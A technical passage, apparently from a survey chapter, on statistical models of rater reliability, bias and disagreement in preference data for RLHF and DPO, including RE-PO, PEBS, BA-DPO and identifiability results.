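Let p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) be the chance that a rater who makes no recording errors prefers A to B. One way to model reliability is to suppose that rater k records the intended choice with probability cₖ and the opposite choice otherwise:

P(rater k picks A) = cₖ·p + (1 − cₖ)·(1 − p)

If cₖ is 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry model. If cₖ is 0.5, the rater's labels carry no information, and if it is below 0.5, a label preferring A is evidence for B.

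The other common approach gives each rater a sharpness βₖ, the multiplier on the reward gap:

P(rater k picks A) = σ(βₖ·(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The two formulas differ most on easy pairs:

| Reward gap | No errors | cₖ = 0.8 | βₖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 98% |

A flip probability suits a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button, no matter how obvious the answer is. If the rater instead skims the responses, missing small differences but noticing large ones, sharpness is a better fit.

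Sharpness also affects how informative a label is. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a label's information about the weights is proportional to βₖ²·P·(1 − P), where P is the rater's chance of picking A. On a near-tie, a label from a rater with a sharpness of 2 therefore provides about four times as much information as one from a rater with a sharpness of 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use such calculations to choose both the rater and the pair to show.

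One reliable rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely to be better before any labels arrive. A rater with cₖ = 0.95 picks A, and two raters with cₖ = 0.6 pick B. The chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if A is better and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if B is better. A is therefore better with probability 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, although a majority vote would choose B. It would take eight raters with cₖ = 0.6 picking B to outweigh the reliable one. The sharpness formula gives a similar result. If the rater who picks A has a sharpness of 3 and the other two have 0.5 each, the best-fitting reward gap favours A by about half a point.

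The calculation assumes that the raters err independently. If the weaker raters all pick the longer answer out of habit, eight labels from them may be worth little more than one.

### How RE-PO learns who is reliable

In practice nobody knows cₖ in advance. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates it while training a policy with DPO. Let p now be the probability that the current policy's implicit reward gives to the choice that rater k recorded in label i. The chance that the label is correct is

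wᵢ = p·cₖ / (p·cₖ + (1 − p)·(1 − cₖ)).

Training then minimises −[wᵢ log p + (1 − wᵢ) log(1 − p)], which gives weight wᵢ to the recorded choice and 1 − wᵢ to the opposite one. The new cₖ is the average of wᵢ over the rater's labels, tracked with a running average that starts at 0.9. When two responses are almost equally good, p is about 0.5 and wᵢ is about cₖ, so unpredictable choices between them don't lower the rater's cₖ.

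Each label pushes the reward gap toward the recorded choice with a force of 1 − p in ordinary DPO and wᵢ − p in RE-PO:

| Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Push in DPO | Push in RE-PO, cₖ = 0.9 | Push in RE-PO, cₖ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

DPO makes its largest updates on labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. RE-PO gives little weight to a label with very low probability, even one from a good rater. The paper describes such labels as reversing the direction of training, but under this formula that happens only when cₖ is below 0.5. When cₖ is above 0.5, wᵢ is always greater than p, so the label still pushes the model toward the recorded choice, but weakly.

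This can remove obvious labelling mistakes. One prompt in UltraFeedback asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number with a short explanation, but the one labelled better then invented further problems and solved several of them wrongly. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

The same rule can penalise a careful rater, because it measures reliability as agreement with a reward that the other raters' labels largely determine. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the more attractive response contains an error that only one rater checks for. Everyone else prefers the attractive response, so the fitted reward is higher for that response. The careful rater then disagrees with the reward on 30% of pairs and gets a reliability of about 0.7, while the others get close to 1.

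*RE-PO* proves that the estimates converge to each rater's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. The paper notes that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust the wrong labels. In one test, simulated raters gave UltraFeedback labels with a growing share flipped at random, and the learned reliabilities closely followed the true ones, defined as agreement with GPT-4o. Random flips are the kind of error that the formula describes, so the test doesn't show whether the estimates stay accurate when many raters share the same errors.

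On MultiPref, the method estimated a reliability for each of the 227 raters. Most were close to 1, but some were much lower. These low estimates remained when the starting value varied from 0.80 to 0.99, so they reflect something in the labels. The raters who received them could be careless people, people with unusual tastes, or experts who notice what others miss.

### What a model-judged score can show

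The main evidence for RE-PO comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's responses with reference responses. The length-controlled score corrects for that model's bias toward long answers.

| Training data | Reliabilities estimated | Policy | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227, one per rater | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| MultiPref | 227, one per rater | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
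| UltraFeedback | one for all labels | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| UltraFeedback | one for all labels | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the two MultiPref gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points, so they don't depend on a single judge. The UltraFeedback rows show that RE-PO also helps without any information about who labelled what. Giving less weight to surprising labels is useful in itself, so comparing RE-PO with plain DPO on MultiPref cannot show how much the individual reliabilities add. A run on MultiPref with a single reliability for all raters would separate the two effects. Some of the Mistral gain on UltraFeedback may also come from tuning, since the score was 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9 but about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

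A model judge can detect answers that are off-task or ignore an instruction, and a policy that stops producing them has improved by most people's standards. The judge's score is weaker evidence of how careful people would judge the answers. Language models also learn from human preferences, so a judge may favor confident or well-formatted answers just as the raters do, and correcting for length removes only one such bias. The score also evaluates the policy as a whole, so it can't show whether the raters with the lowest estimated reliability were careless or just had unusual preferences.

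### A slope and an offset for each rater

Some raters give high scores to everything, and others use only part of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this directly for datasets with numerical scores, such as PRISM. The method takes a finished reward model and predicts the score that rater k gives to a response as

aₖ·r(x, y) + bₖ,

where the slope aₖ is the number of points that rater k adds for each unit of reward and the offset bₖ is the score that rater k gives when the reward is zero.

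An ordinary regression on each rater's scores would overfit, since many raters have given only a few. PEBS therefore shrinks each estimate toward the population value:

shrunk estimate = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population estimate), where ω = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the true values across raters, and V₂ is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate, which falls as the rater gives more scores. For the offset on PRISM, Raj puts V₁ at about 116. The residual standard deviation is 23.5 points, so V₂ is roughly 23.5² / n after n scores. A rater with six scores gets an ω of 0.56, and one with 60 gets 0.93. If both have offsets 20 points above the population's, PEBS uses about 11 of those points for the first rater and 19 for the second.

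Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters with at least six scores each:

| Method | Typical prediction error, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.5 | |
| Separate regression for each rater | 23.7 | −7.0% |
| Separate regression with shrinkage | 23.3 | −8.6% |

The improvement was 7.6% for predicting each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.9% for predicting scores in a conversation the method had not seen. Predictions got worse for 28% of raters. Demographic data could not replace the individual estimates. Among six characteristics, including age and region, the only clear link was between gender and the offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

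The individual slopes and offsets have almost no effect on which response the model ranks first. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the order of responses, and all but one of the 1,394 slopes were positive. The model predicted 68.3% of preferences both with and without the individual slopes and offsets.

Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for the slopes alone. Raj reports that the gain from the offsets appears even after shuffling the rewards between responses, which removes any information about quality. Knowing that a rater is generous is enough to predict that rater's scores better. The offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so only the slope remains in pairwise comparisons, where it plays the same role as βₖ.

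Scale can still matter when a policy trains on the reward. In one experiment on PRISM, a policy trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed once it drifted far from its starting point, and one trained on the corrected reward did not. But doubling a reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty for drift, so a change of scale alone could explain the difference, even if the corrected reward reflects what raters want no better than the uncorrected one.

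PEBS also depends on the type of data. Before fitting it to a new dataset, Raj uses a small sample to forecast the gain. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets with continuous scores or similar data. On MultiPref, where raters choose between five degrees of preference, the forecast was 18% but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj's explanation is that such labels don't fit the normal distributions the method assumes.

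### A bias parameter for a named feature

Neither reliability nor a personal scale can deal with a habit that most raters share, because the raters who have it look reliable. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ask developers to name the suspect feature in advance. Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Bias-Adjusted DPO assumes that

P(rater k picks A) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + θₖ·(g(x, A) − g(x, B))),

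where θₖ is rater k's bias toward the feature. With a bias of 1, a rater choosing between two equally good responses picks the one with the feature 73% of the time.

As in DPO, the policy's log-ratios take the place of the reward. For a label in which rater k preferred w to l, write

u = τ log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − τ log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)) and b = θₖ·(g(x, w) − g(x, l)).

The loss for that label is −log σ(u + b). Training adjusts the policy and the biases together, and the finished policy contains no bias term. If every θₖ is 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

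The gradient shows how the correction works. In DPO, a label pushes the policy toward the preferred response with a weight of σ(−u). Here the weight is σ(−u − b). Take a pair that the policy currently rates as equal, so that u is 0, and a rater with a bias of 1:

| The rater's choice | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The response with the feature | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The response without the feature | 0.50 | 0.73 |
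| Either one, when both or neither have the feature | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A choice changes the policy less when the rater's bias would explain it than when it goes against that bias. Each θₖ rises when the rater picks the corresponding feature more often than the model predicts and falls when they pick it less often.

Developers can use a single θ for all raters, which needs no rater IDs, or write θₖ as a shared mean plus a personal deviation. The labels alone cannot determine the shared mean, because a bias common to all raters produces the same choices as a truly valuable feature. Ferrara and colleagues start all biases at 0 and give them a much higher learning rate than the policy, so the biases absorb most of the preference for the feature before the policy can.

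The result depends on that head start. In a version that trained only a small add-on to the policy, quadrupling the policy's learning rate hardly changed the learned biases, but it cut the share of bias removed from 93% to 72% for one feature and from 84% to 55% for another.

### A test with planted biases

To test the method against known biases, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and added signatures with first names to most of the responses. The names came from lists used in discrimination research, and each suggests both a gender and a race. In some pairs, both responses had the same name or no name. Others showed the same response under two different names, and the rest had different responses with different names.

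Sixty simulated raters, in three groups of 20, supplied four labels per pair. Each rater had a bias for each feature, averaging about 1 toward women's names and about 1 toward names common among Black Americans. All three groups leaned toward women's names, but one group leaned away from names common among Black Americans. The raters' choices followed the formula that BA-DPO assumes, with response quality taken from GPT-4's scores. The test therefore measures whether the method works when its assumptions hold.

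Before preference training, the policy divided its probability about evenly between the groups of names. The table gives the probability of each feature in a signature after training:

| Method | Woman's name, 0.5B model | Black-coded name, 0.5B model | Woman's name, 8B model | Black-coded name, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 52% | 47% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
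| BA-DPO, one bias for everybody | 55% | 61% | 49% | 56% |
| BA-DPO, mean and deviations | 54% | 60% | 49% | 55% |
| Group-DRO | 93% | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| EM-DPO | 92% | 70% | not run | not run |

DPO amplified a moderate bias in the labels until the policy showed it almost every time. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift without lowering the responses' scores from a public reward model, which rated their quality with the signatures stripped out.

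Group-DRO gives more training weight to whichever group of raters currently has the highest loss. It removed at most 18% of the shift, because a bias that all groups share doesn't raise any one group's loss above the others'. EM-DPO, which fits a separate policy to each rater type, put between 54 and 58 of the 60 raters into one type. It left the preference for women's names about as strong as it was under DPO. It reduced the preference for Black-coded names, but only because the final mixture included a policy with the opposite bias, and the result varied widely between runs.

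The correction is smaller in the text the policy writes than in the probabilities it assigns to names. Under the usual sampling settings, which drop unlikely words, 79% of the 0.5B model's signed answers had a Black-coded name before any preference training, compared with 100% after DPO and 91% after BA-DPO. Many of these names begin with the same few fragments of text, such as "La" and "De", so sampling is less likely to drop them. Ferrara and colleagues use the probabilities because they cover every name in the pool.

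Developers also have to declare every feature that matters. When the researchers declared only the gender of the name, the policy still gave Black-coded names a probability of 99%, and only 28% of the shift toward women's names disappeared. The policy had concentrated on Black women's names, so its undeclared bias toward Black-coded names also favored women's names.

### Accurate estimates of individuals, the same policy

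The estimates of individual bias, made from about 430 labels per rater, had a correlation with the planted values of 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. Using these estimates, the 0.5B model correctly predicted 75% of choices between names that signalled different races, the same as with the planted biases. Using one bias for all raters, it predicted 65% correctly and did no better than guessing for the group with the opposite bias.

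Yet the two versions produced almost the same policy, with probabilities that differed by about one percentage point. The policy does not receive the rater's identity as input, so it cannot represent a preference that changes with the rater. Only the average bias can affect it, and a single parameter is enough to remove that bias. In the earlier decomposition, the deviations describe dₖ accurately, but removing them barely improves s.

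A third version, which gave each rater a separate bias without a shared mean, did much worse. Each bias updates only on one person's labels, so the average bias moves too slowly to keep up with the policy. With MultiPref's real raters, this version removed 17% of the extra length that DPO had added. It removed 16% after the researchers reassigned the labels to raters at random, so the rater identities contributed nothing to the correction.

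These simulated raters saw pairs at random and gave similar numbers of labels. Individual estimates might matter more under other conditions. For instance, if the most biased raters had judged most of the medical questions, one average bias would be wrong both for medicine and for everything else. Individual estimates could also identify heavily biased raters during labelling.

### Length in MultiPref

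Real raters may not follow the formula, and nobody knows their true biases. For the test on MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response. In 59% of the judgments, one response was long by this definition, and raters chose it in 73% of those.

| Method | Tokens per answer, 0.5B model | Tokens per answer, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
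| Before training | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everybody | 341 | 344 |
| BA-DPO, mean and deviations | 335 | 347 |
| R-DPO, a fixed length penalty | 311 | 317 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 381 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length, and its two versions again differed little. The right amount to remove is unknown, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore compared how well each policy's implicit reward predicted raters' choices on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that didn't. For the 0.5B model, DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less. R-DPO overcorrected and favoured shorter answers than the raters did.

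Closing the gap shows that the reward no longer relies on length, but the reward may still be a poor guide to quality. In a related set of runs with the 0.5B model, DPO correctly predicted 64% of choices when the lengths differed and 52% when they were similar, while BA-DPO predicted 53% and 52%. Nearly all this small model had learned about the raters was their preference for length, and without it, the model's predictions were barely better than guessing. The judge's quality scores are also hard to interpret, because they rose with length across all the methods. For the 8B model, the judge gave DPO 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1.

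MultiPref would allow a more direct test because two of the four raters on each pair are experts. Developers could fit the biases and the policy to the crowdworkers' labels, then count how often the corrected reward agrees with the experts. Experts may share the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers, so questions with checkable answers would be an even better test. The reward is wrong on those questions if it scores a long incorrect answer above a short correct one.

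### Reliability that changes with the task and the hour

All these methods describe a rater with fixed numbers. Liu and colleagues consider this restrictive, because the same person may judge some kinds of prompts well and others badly, as when a programmer is an excellent judge of code but a poor judge of legal advice. Some models therefore estimate a separate sharpness for each kind of prompt, or predict it from the rater's background, but this leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

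A rater can also change within a working session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material may shift what people prefer, for example toward responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no measurements from people who label preference data, and their evidence on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, so the size of any effect is unknown.

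A small shift in the labels could produce a much larger shift in the policy. If raters give 20% of their labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating response, an even split across all labels becomes 53% to 47%, a reward gap of 0.12. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12 / τ). With τ at 0.1, the value in the BA-DPO experiments, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so two equally likely responses would move to 77% and 23%.

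Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove such a shift. If raters are affected together, more labels also add less precision than they would if the raters were independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

When a rater gets tired, a single reliability estimate averages their better and worse labels. If a rater is right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 65% in the second, a single cₖ would be 0.8, which counts every label as odds of 4 to 1. The early labels should count as 19 to 1 and the late ones as less than 2 to 1. Timestamps would let developers estimate reliability separately for each half and look for drift within sessions. However, if a whole team drifts in the same direction, its labels still agree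 with one another, and the shift becomes part of the shared reward.

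## What rater labels can and cannot reveal

A mixture model can classify careless raters as a group with distinct preferences, and a bias that every rater shares is indistinguishable from quality in the labels. More labels of the same kind solve only some of these problems. Whether the problems can be solved depends largely on what is recorded besides each choice, such as who made it and whether the rater could say that neither response was better.

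### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose half the labels on a pair favour response A and half favour response B, and the data don't show who gave which label. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes what could lie behind such a split. Score a judgment as +1 if the rater prefers A, −1 if the rater prefers B, and 0 if the rater has no preference. If one person could judge the pair afresh many times, their scores would average out to a number between −1 and 1, which is that person's lean. The paper then defines three quantities for each pair:

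- The overall lean, L, is the average lean across raters.
- Stable disagreement, D, is the variance of the lean across raters.
- The no-preference share, N, is the proportion of judgments that score 0.

Many interfaces don't accept a 0. The paper assumes that raters with no preference then pick a response as if by tossing a fair coin. The share of labels for A is (1 + L) / 2, so anonymous labels determine L. The paper's main theorem is that they determine nothing else. Any values of D and N fit the labels equally well, provided that

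N ≤ 1 − |L| and D ≤ 1 − N − L².

With an even split, L is 0, and these limits allow three very different populations:

| Population | D | N | Labels for A | A rater's two labels on the pair differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% of the time |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | never |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% of the time |

Mixtures of the three are also possible. A clear majority is ambiguous too. If 70% of labels favour A, it could be because 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. The same split could also arise if 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% don't care, with half of them picking A by chance.

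A developer would want to treat these populations differently. If raters waver at random, the developer would collect more labels and average them. If they form two camps, the developer would personalise the model, and if they have no preference, the developer would leave the pair out or ask a better question. The paper proves that when two populations produce the same anonymous labels, any test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them. It is also optimistic to assume that undecided raters choose as if by a fair coin. If they tend to pick the longer response, anonymous labels don't even determine L.

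### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

When a rater judges the same pair twice, both labels reflect whatever is stable about that person, while lapses and coin tosses happen afresh. Comparing two rates of disagreement therefore isolates the stable part:

D = 2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with themselves)

For example, if two raters choose opposite responses 50% of the time and a rater who sees the pair again switches 10% of the time, D is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Two equal camps would produce this figure if their members picked their own camp's response about 95% of the time.

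Repeat labels don't determine how many raters had no preference, so in this example N could still be anything from 0 to 0.2. Letting raters abstain reveals N but not D, so a developer needs both kinds of data to know all three quantities. In the paper's simulation, a rule given only anonymous labels did little better than chance at choosing between averaging, personalising and asking again. The rule chose reliably when it had both repeats and abstentions. With repeats alone, it failed to identify the pairs on which many raters had no preference, and with abstentions alone, it failed to distinguish raters who wavered from raters who firmly disagreed with each other.

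Doing this for individual pairs takes many repeated judgments. For the values in the simulation, the paper's guarantee requires about 9,000 on a single pair to be 95% sure of the right decision. The guarantee is very cautious, since the simulation used at most 64, but real datasets often have only one to four labels per pair. The formula for D also holds for averages over many pairs. About 400 repeated judgments, spread over a dataset, would measure the average rate of self-disagreement to within 5 percentage points.

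The method assumes that the two judgments are independent. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes their preferences look firmer than they are. Raters who follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer response, also repeat themselves, and the formula counts that as stable disagreement with raters who pick the shorter one. Swapping the positions of the responses would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but no comparable check exists for length. The paper acknowledges that D may reflect differences in values or a stable nuisance, such as different readings of the task. Repeated judgments can therefore separate lapses from the rater-specific component of the reward, but they can't show how much of that component reflects what raters want rather than their habits.

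### What repeated judgments show in practice

Preference datasets rarely include the same person judging the same pair twice. One small set of repeat judgments comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

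| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The sample is too small to be sure that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though it would be surprising if they weren't. The overall figure limits how accurately a reward model can predict these raters' choices. A rater who picks A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. Even a model that knew these people's preferences perfectly could therefore predict no more than about 80% of their choices. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the study counted a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent. The study can't provide a value for D, because everyone judged answers to their own questions, so there is no rate of disagreement between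 raters to compare with.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for accidental repeats in PRISM. It finds 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. The researchers assigned a cause to each of these 44:

| Apparent cause | Share | Example |
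|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A judgment made up on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 9% | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 2% | Agreement with a political claim scored 63 and 85 |

These are shares of the inconsistent cases only, so they don't show how often PRISM's raters lack preferences overall. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of a few dozen exchanges. PRISM's raters see several responses to an opening message together, so they might reasonably score a standard greeting low beside a better reply and high beside a worse one. The preference pairs that researchers derive from PRISM could be more consistent than the scores.

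Inconsistency can also push labels in one direction. The paper analyses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this could be an effect of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

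A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both label consistently. The paper therefore recommends other checks for differences in interpretation, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria.

The interval between repeats also affects what a changed answer can reveal. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions up to three days apart. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, so researchers can compare changed answers within a session, which are mostly noise, with those between sessions, which may also reflect a change of mind. The 1,227 participants who passed all attention checks gave more stable answers on two of these scenarios than on the other four. A reward model trained on one label per person treats both kinds of change alike.

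Asking raters to confirm their choices is a much less reliable check than asking them the same question again. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which raters did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. The study also found that reward models picked up the resulting errors with no visible change in the usual evaluation scores.

### Ties and slight preferences

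When raters can call a tie, much of their disagreement is between one rater who calls a tie and another who prefers one answer. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the study kept the five who agreed best with each other. In 63% of the disagreements between two of these five, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. When both preferred one answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

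Of every 100 differing judgments, 63 were cases where one rater called a tie and the other stated a preference, and 37 were direct conflicts. A forced choice would have hidden this distinction. If the undecided raters had chosen at random, about half of the 63 would also have become direct conflicts. At least 46% of the visible disagreement would then have come from raters with no preference, and pairs that both raters considered tied would have added to that share.

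This matters for how to read the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Besides the common causes listed earlier, such as length and format, they found five others:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
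| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

The zeros probably reflect differences in the prompts more than differences between the people. A list of causes of disagreement from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much raters will disagree in another, or what they will disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref pairs as divisive, but raters strongly preferred opposite responses on only 11% of all pairs. On the other 28%, one of the two sides had only slight preferences. If those are as unstable as the slight preferences in the three-day test, many of these disagreements might disappear or reverse if the raters labeled the pairs again. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were divisive, and most of these were strong conflicts (15% of all pairs).

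Zhang and colleagues' coding shows that the responses differed in ways people could reasonably disagree about, but not that the same raters would make the same choices again.

### Why anonymous labels cannot give the average reward

Stable disagreement also matters to developers who want only one reward for everybody. In the earlier example with three types of rater, two types preferred medium summaries to short ones by 1 point and the third preferred short ones by 3 points. In a second population, everyone has the same reward, 0.013 for medium summaries and 0 for the others. In both populations, medium beats short and long 50.3% of the time each, and short beats long 50% of the time. Anonymous labels from the two populations look identical, although medium has the lowest average reward in the first and the highest in the second.

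Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of rater, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. This holds even if choices follow a continuous rule other than Bradley-Terry.

They then show how far a little information about raters goes. For a pair of responses, let g be the average reward gap and V the variance of that gap across raters. The chance that a random rater picks the first response is approximately

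σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect uses only σ(g). For medium against short summaries, g is −0.33, so σ(g) is 41.7%, well below the true figure of 50.3%. V is 3.56, and including it raises the estimate to 48.9%.

Standard estimators can't obtain V from anonymous labels either, but they can when the data link two labels to the same person. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model on such linked labels to predict the chance that one person would make both of two given choices. They then enter the same choice twice. The predicted chance, minus the square of the overall chance of that choice, is the variance across raters in how likely they are to make it. This variance equals D / 4, so it measures the same stable disagreement as before on a different scale. Raters never have to judge a pair twice, because the model extrapolates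 from their labels on different pairs, but the method does require it to extrapolate well.

Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function gives an accurate V only if raters differ little. In the summary example, it gives 1.76 instead of 3.56, so the estimate reaches only 45.3% instead of 50.3%. This error may explain why a stronger correction than the theory prescribes brought the policy closer to the best one in their simulations.

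### The cost of an exact answer

DPO can recover the average reward exactly if someone of every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues recover it by training only on the pairs where all types agree. If the types choose independently, the odds that everyone prefers A rather than everyone preferring B are the product of the types' individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the types' reward gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

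The three types above all prefer medium to short 2.5% of the time and all prefer short to medium 6.9% of the time. The logarithm of 2.5 / 6.9 is −1, which is the sum of 1, −3 and 1. The types disagree in the other 91% of cases, which the method discards. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to reach the right one must ignore every case of disagreement.

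The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF with three simulated rater types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled reward. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The main difficulty in practice is that real raters would have to judge most pairs many times.

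Developers can use all the labels by training a separate reward model for each rater type. They can then average these rewards, relabel the data with the average and run DPO. This takes more training and storage, and it works only if the types' rewards are identifiable.

Even unlimited labels can't reveal the size of a known rater's rewards, because they determine only the product of the reward gap and the rater's sharpness, meaning how consistently the rater chooses the higher-reward response. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same sharpness for everybody, so a distracted rater appears to care less than an attentive one with the same preferences. Averaging individual rewards then gives the distracted rater less influence.

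### Choosing from three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues study when the data determine how preferences are distributed in the population, assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that one two-way choice per rater is never enough. Their proof uses a population split evenly between people with some set of weights and people with exactly the opposite weights. The two halves have opposite preferences of equal strength, so every comparison comes out at 50%. Doubling the weights or setting them to zero would give the same result.

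Choices among three responses can distinguish populations that two-way comparisons cannot. Suppose long, medium and short answers score 1, 0 and −1 on a length feature. In one population, half the raters give this feature a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2. The medium answer is every rater's second choice, so raters pick it from the three only 12% of the time. In a second population, where nobody cares about length, raters would pick it 33% of the time. In two-way comparisons, both populations choose each response half the time.

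The economist Jeremy Fox and three colleagues proved the general theorem in 2012, in work on consumer choice. In a large enough sample, one choice per person from three or more options can recover the whole distribution of weights if three conditions hold. The features must vary freely over a range around zero, extreme weights must not be too common, and what raters see must be unrelated to their preferences. PRISM does not meet the last condition because its participants wrote their own prompts, and somebody who asks about abortion may have different preferences from somebody who asks for a recipe.

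Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO with three artificial personalities. Letting raters choose from three responses instead of two raised its average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for the two personalities that are exact opposites, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Policies trained with the personalities known still did far better. A choice from three options contains more information than a choice from two, so some improvement was likely anyway.

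The "necessity" of three-way preferences in the title of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper applies only when each rater gives very few labels. They show that two-way choices determine a rater's weights if the rater judges enough varied pairs. The number of pairs required grows with the number of features, and they consider it prohibitive for realistic reward models. Methods that learn a few dozen shared features can avoid this problem, since about 30 labels were enough to fit a new simulated rater to the Reward Feature Model. Labels that a dataset already links to their raters may therefore be more useful than a new interface for collecting three-way preferences.

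### The level of a shared bias

Ferrara and colleagues model each rater as having a bias θₖ toward a named feature. They prove that, in this model, labels with rater IDs determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias, which determines how a shared habit affects the policy.

Consider two raters who compare answers that are equally good apart from length. One favours the longer answer at log-odds of 1.5, which means choosing it 82% of the time. The other does so at log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. Several explanations fit:

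| Value of length | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | First rater's log-odds | Second rater's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

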